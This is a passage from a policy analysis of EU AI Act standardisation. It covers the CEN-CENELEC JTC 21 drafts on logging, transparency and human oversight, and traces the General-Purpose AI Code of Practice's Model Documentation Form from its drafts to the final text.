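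CEN and CENELEC held an enquiry from November 2025 to February 2026 on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard. ETUC notes that the standard is not intended to be harmonised under the AI Act. Certified companies can probably reuse some of their work for EN 18286. Their certificates would not be evidence of legal compliance, but a buyer could easily think they were if they referred to a "European standard on AI management".

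### The February 2025 review

The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, when the text that covered transparency was about three months old. StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024), a notice from the EU scheme that funds standards experts, reports that JTC 21 circulated a working draft of this text on 12 November 2024 and gave national experts until 10 December to comment. The notice describes the contents as "high-level horizontal requirements", meaning general rules for every sector.

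The Commission's main objections to the drafts as a whole concerned how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fit together, and their structure and scope. All three objections could apply to a framework that covered logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness in general terms, but the Commission has not said which drafts it meant.

According to the Commission, defects in other sectors' standards were often found only after the drafters had finished, which led to rejections or more revisions. To avoid this, officials reviewed the AI drafts early, using the same checklist that will guide their final review. Under the checklist, drafters must not interpret the law, leave room for arbitrary choices or repeat legal requirements unsuitably. It also calls for reproducible tests, so that others can objectively verify compliance.

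These criteria are hard to satisfy together for Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires instructions for use that are comprehensible to deployers. The Act does not define "comprehensible", and drafters could try to turn it into a requirement in several ways.

| Possible clause | Result under the checklist |
|---|---|
| Instructions shall be comprehensible to deployers | Repeats the law and leaves the choice to each provider |
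| Instructions shall use plain language and explain technical terms | Two assessors could disagree about whether the same text passes |
| Instructions shall reach a fixed score on a readability formula | Reproducible, but the formula measures words and sentences, so a clear text about the wrong facts would pass |
| Of 20 typical users, at least 16 shall answer eight out of ten questions about the output correctly | Reproducible and verifiable, but the pass mark interprets the word "comprehensible" |

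The last clause comes closest to the purpose of Article 13, but it also breaks the rule against interpretation most plainly. The drafters could avoid the problem by requiring the test without a pass mark. A provider would put the questions to 20 typical users and print the share of correct answers in the instructions. An employer could then compare two hiring tools, and an authority would decide whether a score of 60 per cent was good enough.

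The drafters would still have to decide who counts as a typical user and who writes the questions. These decisions could matter as much as the pass mark, just as the tobacco committee's decision to leave the filter holes open mattered as much as the legal limit on tar. But anyone could read these choices in the standard and object to them, which is harder when each provider privately decides what its customers can understand.

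The Commission's reviews have substantially changed at least one draft. In late 2025 officials examined the working draft on cybersecurity and listed the improvements it would need before it could support a presumption of conformity. According to ETUC, the drafting team responded with a comprehensive rewrite. Officials may have written none of the new text, but the drafters could hardly ignore their list.

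### The acceleration of October 2025

In September 2025 the committee's secretariat explained the delays to national governments in a set of slides, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). It said that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, and that consensus took time. The secretariat gave August 2026 as its new deadline, a year later than the date in the European Parliament's briefing. It had already shortened administrative steps, added resources, and asked national bodies to send only comments that reflected a national consensus.

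CEN and CENELEC's technical boards then went further. On 30 September they postponed new projects that were unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Two weeks later they adopted what CEN and CENELEC called an exceptional and temporary package, meant to make the standards available by the end of 2026. It made two changes to the normal procedure:

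- A small group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would receive the results "for information and final comments".
- If a draft won enough votes at public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote. JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

CEN and CENELEC announced that they had consulted the Annex III organisations, but did not include these organisations' opinions in the announcement. CEN and CENELEC defended the package as a balance between timely delivery and inclusiveness, and pointed out that every draft would still go to an open enquiry.

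The first change favours people who can already give the work a lot of time, usually because their employers pay for it. A consumer expert who follows one working group part-time would see the text only when it was nearly finished. But small drafting teams are normal in standardisation, and a committee of well over a hundred people cannot write sentences together.

The second change is more serious. Normally a national body sees how the working group has responded to its comments before it casts its final vote, but under the package it has to vote first. If it votes yes and adds comments, companies may use the uncorrected standard to prove compliance for years while JTC 21 prepares the next version.

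If the quality management draft had passed its enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could have published the text as it stood.

The package also makes the Commission's review more important. In November 2025 its representatives told JTC 21 that they would check every requested standard before public enquiry, using the same kind of assessment that decides whether a standard is eligible for citation. A draft that passes this check and then wins the vote could go straight to publication. In that case the Commission's comments would shape the first edition, but comments from national bodies, companies and civil society could affect only the second.

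The measures have not produced the standards on time. The risk management and logging drafts reached enquiry only in May 2026, and the catalogue lists the logging standard for publication on 30 May 2027. If the Commission then takes three months to review and cite it, as it did with EN 18286, providers will have about three months before the rules for hiring tools and similar systems apply on 2 December 2027.

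### One framework becomes three drafts

The transparency text has changed its number, its title and the topics it is grouped with several times. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229* (2025), an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue, describes part 1 of the framework as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. Part 2 dealt with accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 circulated a revised part 1 with the editor's replies to comments in December 2025, and planned to send it to enquiry on 23 January 2026. Members who disagreed with the replies had until 4 January to object. The working group dealt with their objections in two meetings that week and sent the text to the Commission.

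That version never went to enquiry. By 11 March, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) listed a new part 3 on "Transparency and human oversight", which did not cover logging. By July, the Luxembourg data sheet listed logging, transparency and human oversight as three separate parts. The committee split the text soon after the Commission received it, which suggests that the Commission's assessment played a role, especially since officials had criticised the structure and scope of the drafts a year earlier.

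Logging is now part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and the enquiry on it began on 28 May 2026. Human oversight is part 3. The German enquiry on that part ran until 7 October, and DIN (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) offered the draft for sale from €105.20. Part 2, on transparency, seems to be the slowest. According to its two-sentence abstract, it will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market. VDE (2026), the German association for electrical engineering, still called it a draft in *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems*, published on 3 November 2026.

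ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 12792, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems*, in November 2025. According to its abstract, the standard classifies the items of information about an AI system, explains what they mean, and relates them to the objectives of different stakeholders. The Slovenian edition (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2025) is numbered EN ISO/IEC 12792, which means that the taxonomy is also a European standard.

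The other document, ISO/IEC TS 6254, describes objectives and approaches for explainability. "TS" stands for "technical specification", which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or agreement on a full standard is not expected soon.

| Text | What a provider has to produce | For whom | Check on whether the reader understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1, logging (draft) | Automatic logs, technical documentation and instructions for use | Authorities, deployers and the provider itself | No separate clause |
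| prEN 18229-2, transparency (draft) | Information that meets Article 13 | Deployers | Not settled |
| prEN 18229-3, human oversight (draft) | Support for interpreting outputs, training material, instructions for use | The people who oversee the system | A clause on testing for automation bias |
| ISO/IEC 12792, taxonomy | Nothing compulsory | Any stakeholder | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254, explainability | Nothing compulsory | Organisations that want to explain outputs | None required |

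DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the contents of the draft standard for Article 14, on human oversight, which include a clause on testing for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. This clause comes closer than anything else in these texts to checking how information affects a person, but it is not in the standard for Article 13. A user may resist a bad recommendation because the instructions were clear or because experience has taught her to ignore the tool, so the test would give only indirect evidence about the instructions.

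### Explainability in the standards

VDE takes its definitions from an ISO/IEC technical report on software testing. The report defines transparency as the "level of accessibility to the algorithm and data used" and explainability as the level of understanding of how the system "came up with a given result". Under the first definition, a provider that released its source code and training data would be highly transparent even if no recruiter could understand either. Article 13 instead requires that deployers be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately, which a provider could achieve without releasing any code. A standard that adopted the report's definition of transparency would be stricter than the law and less useful to most deployers.

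The technical specification on explainability is closer to the law's purpose. According to BSI, it gives organisations a practical framework for explaining decisions meaningfully to the people concerned, such as clinicians and financial advisers. BSI also cites its own survey, in which 62 per cent of people wanted a standard way to report concerns or errors in AI tools and 57 per cent thought that vulnerable people needed protection to benefit from AI. The survey shows demand for complaints procedures and safeguards, but not that people want explanations or would understand them.

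No law requires providers of high-risk systems to follow TS 6254. Article 13 does not require explanatory features, so a hiring tool can omit them unless the final transparency standard adds such a requirement. JTC 21's basis for adding one would be uncertain, because requiring every system to explain its outputs would go beyond the Act.

### Instructions for a hiring tool

A tool might score job applications from 0 to 100 and recommend an interview for everyone above 60. Under Article 13, its instructions must identify the provider and describe the tool's characteristics, capabilities and limitations, including its accuracy. They must also cover planned changes, human oversight, the hardware the tool needs, maintenance, and how to use the logs.

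Suppose the provider tested the tool on 1,000 applications, of which 100 came from suitable candidates. The tool recommended 80 of the suitable candidates and 90 of the 900 unsuitable ones. It was right about 890 of the 1,000 applications, so the provider can truthfully print "accuracy: 89 per cent".

The tool recommended 170 people and 80 of them were suitable, so a recommended candidate has a 47 per cent chance of being suitable, though a recruiter who reads this may assume it is 89 per cent. The chance is that low because suitable candidates were rare in the test, and it would be higher in a stronger pool. The recruiter needs the 47 per cent to decide how carefully to check the recommendations, and the number of suitable candidates in the test pool to judge whether that figure applies to her own vacancy.

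Article 13 requires providers to state the level of accuracy and the metrics they used, and the 89 per cent figure does that. It also requires, where applicable, information that enables deployers to interpret the output. A strict authority could demand the second figure under that provision, while a provider could argue that an experienced recruiter knows not to treat a score as conclusive. The transparency standard could settle the argument with one sentence requiring every provider of a tool that selects people to state what share of its selections were correct, and on what kind of pool. That requirement would be clear and verifiable, but it would also interpret Article 13, so the drafters would have to persuade the Commission that it only fills in a technical detail.

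The human oversight draft may cover some of the work. It has clauses on helping designated persons interpret outputs, training material for them, and functions for disregarding, overriding or reversing a result. The designated person in this example would be the recruiter. Under the heading on automation bias, a provider could give recruiters applications in which some high scores are plainly wrong, and count how often they follow the tool anyway. If most did, the provider would have reason to rewrite the instructions or redesign the screen. Much would depend on who chose the recruiters and whether the result had to appear in the instructions.

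The logging draft shows in more detail how JTC 21 handles a vague legal term. Article 12 of the Act requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. The draft repeats this wording and requires the provider to determine the level, but adds a table of questions about each hazardous situation the provider has identified. One question is whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the logs must go back far enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it.

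Rejected applicants may take months to notice a pattern. If the provider regards a lost job as irreversible harm, it must ensure that the scores still exist when an older applicant complains of discrimination. But if it reasons that the applicant can find work elsewhere, it answers "no" and this requirement does not apply. The answer to this seemingly factual question depends on how seriously the provider takes the loss of a job. The table still improves on the bare word "appropriate", because the provider has to give an answer that an authority can dispute.

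The logging draft also defines traceability for a fairly small audience. The logs must permit "a sufficient account" of how the system functioned, so that an authority or the provider can verify that it worked as intended. Another clause covers events that help deployers monitor the system. The definition does not include the applicant, who would depend on the authority or the employer to look into the logs.

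### Value choices and common procedures

Hallensleben accepts part of the case against such standards, telling Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on processes more than on specific outcomes, which "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". Kris Shrishak gave the example of a company that follows every prescribed step for detecting bias in its data and has a compliant system, "and then the harm may still be there". The Observatory also cites the academic Charlotte Högberg, who calls standardising social values as if they were technical matters "technological solutionism".

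The criticism fits the drafts quite well. The risk management draft sets out methods for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but doesn't specify how much risk is too much. The quality management draft mentions several ways to check that a provider has controlled risks to fundamental rights, including consultation with affected people and review by independent experts. But these appear in a note on what such checks "can include", and the draft's annex on consultation is informative, meaning that nobody has to follow it.

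The Commission shares the blame for this with the drafters, since its checklist tells them to avoid interpreting the law. A committee that set a maximum error rate for hiring tools would be making a decision that many of its critics think private bodies have no right to make. Critics who object that the standards are too empty want more detailed standards, while critics who object that private bodies are deciding about rights want the legislators or the Commission to set the limits.

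Drafters also make value choices in less noticed places, such as a standard's scope. According to ETUC, the draft on bias addresses bias that the provider or deployer did not intend, "in line with their specifications". Suppose an employer specifies that it wants recent graduates. The hiring tool will then score most older applicants lower, and the provider could argue that this is intended and therefore outside the standard. Discrimination law would still apply, but the employer might have no figures from the provider showing the disparity.

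Defenders of common procedures also have a good case, particularly on information. In *BS EN ISO/IEC 12792*, Ivan Serwano of BSI argues that transparency helps people understand how others develop and use an AI system, and so manage the risks. A shared list of items makes this easier. If all hiring tools report the same measure of accuracy, an authority does not have to learn a new method for each provider, a small provider without a legal department knows what to write, and a missing figure is easy to spot. None of this requires agreement on how accurate a hiring tool ought to be.

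The gain depends on the procedure producing something that others can compare or dispute, such as a reported share of correct recommendations or the printed results of a test on readers. A requirement that the provider "consider" its readers' needs would produce only the provider's own record that it did, and an inspector could do as little with that record as with the packaging files.

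## The Code of Practice that stands in for a standard

No committee is writing a European standard for the models behind ChatGPT or Gemini. Their providers have had to comply with Article 53 since August 2025. They turn to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 for details. Its Transparency chapter contains a form that lists what a provider should record about a model and who may see each entry. The three earlier drafts are public, so anyone can see how the list changed.

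### Why there is a code and no standard

Article 53(4), in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives providers three ways to show that they comply. They may rely on a code of practice "until a harmonised standard is published". Once one exists, following it gives them a presumption of conformity. Otherwise they must satisfy the Commission by "alternative adequate means". Following the Code does not give them that presumption, and its objectives state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory that filled in every field may therefore still have to defend its documentation if the AI Office finds it thin.

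The word "published" could mean publication by the standards bodies or in the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 at the end of July 2026, and the Commission's citation applied from mid-October. If a standard for models followed the same timetable and "published" meant publication by the standards bodies, providers would lose the right to rely on the Code some eleven weeks before they could rely on the standard instead. The legislators more likely meant publication in the Official Journal.

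Article 40 requires the Commission to request standards "without undue delay", but adds "as applicable" for general-purpose models, and the Commission has used that latitude. The Commission framed its current request to CEN and CENELEC around the free movement of high-risk systems. That request would be hard to extend to general-purpose models because it applies the law's requirements in light of a system's intended purpose, such as hiring, and a general-purpose model has hundreds of possible purposes.

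In *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (MLex, November 2025), Bertuzzi reported that the Commission wanted to test the Code first and base standards on the experience, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. That date is realistic, because EN 18286 took 41 months from request to citation. At the same pace, a request in January 2027 would lead to a cited standard in June 2030. As of October 2026, the Commission had made no such request.

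*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) describes the Code as help for companies while external bodies develop the technical standards, but no external body has begun developing standards for models. The drafts also became less definite about the Code's role as a bridge to standards. In the November 2024 draft, signatories were to recognise that the Code "serves as a bridge" to harmonised standards, and from December that it "may serve" as one. The final Transparency chapter has no such clause.

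The technical reason to wait is that models change quickly, so a standard could be out of date when it arrives. Waiting also means that a document written in ten months for voluntary use may define the documentation duties for five years.

### Who wrote it

In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen experts to lead four working groups. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, including the absence of financial interests. *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, describes the Code's developers as academics and industry stakeholders, which is fair for the wider process but not for the people who drafted the text.

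Nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening plenary on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chairs received 427 submissions to an initial consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They allowed two weeks for comments on the first draft, just under four weeks over Christmas and New Year for the second, and less than three weeks for the third. A company with a policy department can meet these deadlines more easily than a charity with one specialist.

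The chairs decided what went into the Code, and none of the participants had a vote. At CEN and CENELEC, by contrast, national bodies can reject a draft, as they did with the first version of EN 18286. Once the Code was written, the Commission and the AI Board assessed whether it was adequate, and companies decided whether to sign it.

Model providers had a channel that others lacked. They attended their own workshop on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared, and the chairs held more provider workshops in later rounds. When the third draft came out in March 2025, the European Commission (2025) again offered dedicated workshops to providers and to representatives of the member states. It added that the chairs "plan to invite" civil society and downstream industry to additional ones, but the documentation form already existed by then.

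Part of this imbalance comes from the Act. Under Article 56 the AI Office may invite providers to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and downstream providers "may support the process". Providers know best which records they keep and what it would cost to keep more, but the companies that build products on the models receive half of the documentation and would know best what was missing from it.

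### The complaint about the consultancies

The AI Office also hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, to help with the drafting. In June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that monitors lobbying, took the matter to the European Ombudsman. Kroet (2025) reported their case for Euronews in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The tender had excluded bidders with conflicting interests that "may negatively affect the contract performance". Wavestone had announced in 2023 that it would help Microsoft bring its Copilot assistant to French companies, and in 2024 it received a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award. Intellera belongs to the Accenture group, which earns a lot from generative AI services.

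The two organisations had also published a report claiming that large technology companies enjoyed "structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules. The Commission denied that these companies had more access than others. Kroet reports no answer on the consultancies. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that, according to the complainants, the Commission had not responded by early June.

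The business ties were public and seem hard to reconcile with at least the spirit of the tender. The complaint is less convincing about the consequences of those ties. Wavestone earns money by installing Microsoft's products, so it has reason to keep Microsoft happy, but it also benefits from good documentation. The opening statements of the three drafts list the consultations, workshops and meetings with governments but do not mention the consultancies, so an outsider cannot tell whether the firms took minutes or proposed wording.

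### The Model Documentation Form

Two of the thirteen experts are named on the Transparency chapter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) sets out one commitment, to document the model, keep the documentation up to date, give it to those entitled to it, and protect it from alteration. A provider may use the Model Documentation Form or its own layout that records at least the same information.

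Each field of the form has boxes for three recipients: the AI Office, the national authorities and downstream providers.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses, acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture, in about 20 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
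| Main steps of training, key design choices and reasons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types and sources of data, cleaning and filtering | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | To two significant figures | To one | No |
| Measures against unsuitable data and bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training time | Days, and days of work per type of chip | A range | No |
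| Computation used in training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes, or "N/A" | Yes, or "N/A" | No |
| Hardware, software and tools needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |

Downstream providers should receive their part without having to ask. The authorities receive theirs only after the AI Office requests it. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only items that are strictly necessary at that moment. A national authority has to go through the AI Office, for example when it investigates a hiring tool built on another company's model.

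The AI Office sets a deadline in each request. If a downstream provider needs more information than the form contains, the model provider must answer within 14 days, unless the circumstances are exceptional. This covers only information the downstream provider needs for a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and trade secrets remain protected. When documentation changes, the model provider must keep the old versions until ten years after it placed the model on the market.

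This chapter only requires a provider to publish contact information that people can use to request access. Signatories are "encouraged to consider" releasing more.

The coarse figures sometimes depart from the Act. Annex XII requires that downstream providers receive the number of parameters, but the form gives them only a range, the highest being "more than 1 trillion". A buyer comparing two models in that range could not tell which is larger. The loss is modest, because buyers care more about a model's performance than its size, but the form has no field for performance either.

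No field in the form requires explainability either. The closest is "Decision rationale", where the provider describes in about 200 words how and why it made the key design choices in training. This explains the developers' decisions, not the model's answers, and downstream providers don't receive it. If an insurer builds a claims assistant on the model and a customer asks why the assistant recommended refusal, the form will not help the insurer reply. The omission is consistent with the Act, which does not require more than this for general-purpose models.

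*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, widen existing gaps in knowledge between model providers, companies that build systems and organisations that use them. The chairs wrote in all three drafts that agents might need measures of their own, but in the final form "autonomous systems" appear only as an example of what a provider might build with a model. A provider can complete the form without recording what happened when it let the model send emails or delete files.

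### From the first draft to the final text

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published in November, contained a table of information with references to the annexes of the Act. A month later, the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) made the table much more detailed. In March 2025, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) replaced the table with the first version of the form.

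| Subject | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of data from each source | Authorities and downstream providers | Authorities only | Removed | Not included |
| Names of web crawlers | Not in the table | Authorities | Removed | Not included |
| Firms that write or label data | Not named | Names, locations, number of workers | Methods and resources only | Methods and resources only |
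| Test results | Tests and results | All tests and results | Only for models with systemic risk | Not in the form |
| Energy | Consumption, with location, sources and emissions as examples | Consumption, energy mix, emissions, owner and location of hardware | Consumption | Consumption, or "N/A" |
| Acceptable use policy | Ten required elements | Ten required elements | A link, or a statement that none exists | A link, or a statement that none exists |
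| Replies to downstream providers | No deadline | No deadline | "Timely manner" | 14 days |
| Storage of old versions | No period | No period | Ten years after withdrawal | Ten years after launch |

The text was most extensive in the second draft, released in December. Under that draft, providers would have had to tell the authorities which company employed the people who labelled their data, where those people worked and how many there were. The March draft dropped these requirements, but providers must still describe any AI models that generated synthetic training data.

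Smaller edits also reduced what providers have to disclose. Under the March version, a company that fine-tuned someone else's model had to attach or link to the original model's documentation, or state that it could not get it. The final text requires it only to name the original model. The March version also had a separate field for measures against personal data in the training material. The final text merged this field with the one on illegal content and limited it to personal data "leading to its unlawful processing", so a provider that believes its processing is lawful may have little to write.

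The new storage rule matters most for models that stay in use. If a company launches a model in 2026 and withdraws it in 2032, the March text would have required it to keep old versions of the documentation until 2042. The final text lets it delete them in 2036, when products built on the model may still be running.

Some of the changes did not favour providers. The 14-day deadline is much firmer than "timely manner", and the first two drafts had no deadline that downstream providers could rely on. The form also makes models easier to compare than free text would, even though its fields are short.

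The first two drafts promised key performance indicators, meaning measurable signs that a provider had fulfilled a commitment. The third draft dropped them and stated that they were not expected in the final version. The Code therefore specifies what a provider should document but includes little about how good that documentation has to be.

### Test results and energy

Two of these changes are hard to explain by the wording of the Act. Article 53(1)(a) requires every provider's documentation to include the testing process and "the results of its evaluation". The first draft followed this closely and also asked providers to state if they had done no testing. The final chapter covers only the items in Annex XII and the first section of Annex XI, neither of which lists test results. The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires providers of models with systemic risk to document their evaluations,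 but providers of other models can complete the whole form without recording any results.

The duty in Article 53 still applies, and the AI Office may request additional information. But a small provider that uses the form as a checklist, as intended, could easily miss that duty. A company that builds on the model can't ask for test results it doesn't know exist.

The change on energy led to an official inquiry. Annex XI requires providers to document a model's "known or estimated" energy consumption, and lets them base an estimate on the computing resources used. The form permits "N/A" if the provider cannot make an estimate because a supplier of computing power or hardware has withheld critical information. In October 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the Ombudsman that this exemption violates the Act (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint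 over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

The text of the Act supports Lagodinsky, and the form weakens the case for an exemption. It requires providers to tell the AI Office how long they trained the model in "hardware days", and gives 400,000 days of work by Nvidia A100 chips as an example. Each chip draws up to 400 watts, so the chips in the example used at most about 3,840 megawatt-hours, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. That figure is rough, but it is an estimate, and a provider that knows its hardware days can make one quickly.

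Before he went to the Ombudsman, Lagodinsky had asked the Commission to amend the Code. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. Lagodinsky had also suggested that the Commission approve the Code by an implementing act, so that it would apply uniformly across the EU. Anjinho opened the inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*, 2026) and listed it among her ongoing cases that spring (The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*).

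If the Commission is right, it has less control over a code than over a standard. It could cite the radio equipment standard and still withhold the presumption of conformity from devices without a password. By its own account, it could not do the same with two letters in a form in the code.

The Commission can also settle the question under Article 53(5), which empowers it to lay down methods for measuring computation and energy. The form's fields on methodology apply only "in the absence of" such rules. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission has ordered a study on measurement and held a consultation. In the consultation, the Commission said that a full picture requires data on computing resources, electricity and hardware. The December draft would have collected more of this data than the final form does.

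### Training data, from the annex to the public summary

Suppose a provider trains a model on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). It collected 60 per cent of the text with its own web crawlers and took 20 per cent from public datasets. Another 15 per cent came from users of its other products, and an AI model generated the remaining 5 per cent.

Annex XI requires the provider to document the type and provenance of the data, how it obtained, selected and cleaned the data, the number of data points, and their scope and main characteristics. The provider must also describe its measures to detect unsuitable sources and bias. Annex XII entitles downstream providers only to information on the data's type, provenance and curation methods.

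In the form, the provider ticks four boxes for provenance: web crawling, publicly available datasets, user data and synthetic data. The AI Office can obtain the figure of 15 trillion tokens. A national authority would see 20 trillion, a third too high, because its figure is rounded to one significant digit. A downstream provider gets the four ticks and about 300 words on how the provider cleaned the data. The form puts the languages and subjects the data cover in a field for the authorities, so a company planning an Estonian-language assistant would have to request that information and wait up to 14 days.

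None of them would learn from the form that 15 per cent of the text came from users, because the four ticks would be the same if the share were 1 per cent or 80. Under the November draft, both the authorities and the downstream providers would have received the shares. The chairs may have dropped the shares because the annexes don't mention them, though "provenance" could reasonably include how much came from each source.

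The public gets its information from the summary of training content that Article 53(1)(d) requires. The AI Office, not the independent chairs, wrote the template for that summary. The European Commission (2024) announced a proposal for early 2025 and said it aimed to take the Code participants' comments into account. Its timeline was to discuss the template with the member states and the Parliament and adopt it in the second quarter of 2025. The AI Office published it on 24 July, nine days before the duty took effect.

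The template is mandatory whether or not a company signs the Code, and it also applies to providers of open-source models. For crawled data, a provider must name its crawlers and list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by the amount of content it took from them. Smaller companies may list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A newspaper may therefore find its website in the public summary, while the form sent to the model's business customers has only a tick beside "web crawling".

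The chairs removed the crawlers' names from the documentation, but the Code's copyright rules also dealt with crawlers. The first draft would have required signatories to publish the names under those rules, and the final Copyright chapter still requires steps that let rights holders obtain information about crawlers and how they treat websites' instructions. This makes the information more accessible to the public than it would have been under the December table.

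The AI Office's template also shaped the form. In March, the form's list of data sources included a box for data that people had written or labelled, often through outside firms. The final form has no such box, and the independent experts took its categories for training data from the officials' template.

### When a matching submission proves influence

Companies criticised the earlier drafts as too restrictive, while publishers and other rights holders complained of a conflict with copyright law, according to Kroet. Most of the cuts after December match the companies' criticism, but this is weak evidence of their influence, because almost any cut would match a complaint that a text is too restrictive.

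The drafts do not attribute any change to a particular submission. In March the chairs wrote that feedback had led to "substantial changes", but they did not say whose feedback. In December they had warned that an unchanged passage might be one they had not yet dealt with, so a clause that survived is not evidence that they considered and rejected a request to delete it. Outsiders can read every draft of the Code, but no answers to submissions have been published. The JTC 21 editor answers every comment on the transparency standard, but those answers are not public either.

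A more specific match between a request and a change would be better evidence, but its value would depend on whether the chairs had another reason to make the change. A hypothetical letter from a model provider in January 2025 might ask the chairs not to require the names of firms that label data. That item was gone in March, but the chairs might have removed it anyway, because the Act does not mention these firms and the chairs had promised to stay close to the Act. The letter would show that the company got what it wanted, but not that its request caused the change.

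The rule on test results is different because Article 53 names them. If only one provider had proposed limiting them to models with systemic risk, the match between its proposal and the final text would be hard to dismiss. The match would be stronger if the final text repeated an unusual phrase from the letter, as the energy exemption might with "lack of critical information from a compute or hardware provider". It would still matter who benefits, since that exemption is worth more to a small European developer that rents its computing power than to Google, which runs its own data centres.

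Downstream companies had strong reason to want the 14-day deadline, while model providers had little. Its addition between March and July suggests that the chairs also listened to downstream companies, or that the AI Office insisted on it.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that wide discretion for providers, combined with industry's part in setting standards, could dilute the rules for AI agents. This argument does not require proof of influence on any one clause. The form does leave a lot to the provider, which can choose, for example, whether to list the uses it intends or the uses it prohibits. Customers learn very little about what a model is good for from a list of three prohibited uses.

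### Signatories, refusals and the Taskforce

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI, along with smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The Commission promises that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

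xAI signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either.

Companies that rejected the Code still owe the same information under Article 53. Officials who assess an alternative will probably compare it with the Code's form, since they have no other list as detailed, and a company that left out a field would have to explain why. The Code may therefore influence these companies' documentation too.

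The AI Office may encourage and facilitate updates to the Code, but the third draft states that signatories would have to sign them, so a company could stay with the old version or leave. The Commission has a stronger power over Annexes XI and XII, which the independent experts interpreted. Article 53(6) lets it amend them as technology develops. If it added the share of data from each source to Annex XI, every provider would have to document it, regardless of the Code.

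The Code is now interpreted largely in the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up and the AI Office chairs. Its stated purpose is to apply the Code coherently. At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how providers could assess risks using data on how a model is used after release, and reviewed the duty to inform rights holders about web crawlers (CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026)). It also insisted that providers use "marginal-risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances. These clauses let a company go further with a risky model because a competitor has already released one.

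In the Taskforce, companies can hear how the AI Office, their supervisor, interprets the rules they must follow, and the AI Office can correct self-serving interpretations before they spread. Downstream providers, rights holders and researchers have no comparable place there, although they are the ones who would notice that a 300-word description was useless. If the Taskforce agrees on what "good understanding" requires, a company that builds on the models may learn of it only from the documentation it receives.

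### The code on AI-generated content

The AI Office has run a second drafting process, for a code on Article 50, which covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content. The first draft, from December 2025, has one part for companies that offer generative tools and must mark their output, and another for organisations that publish deep fakes or certain AI-written texts and must label them. In spring 2026, a few months before Article 50 took effect, the European Commission still described the code as in preparation.

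The presumption of conformity does not cover Article 50, so no harmonised standard is due to replace this code. A company that follows the code's recommendations for marking images will have to defend its choice if an authority finds the marks too easy to remove.

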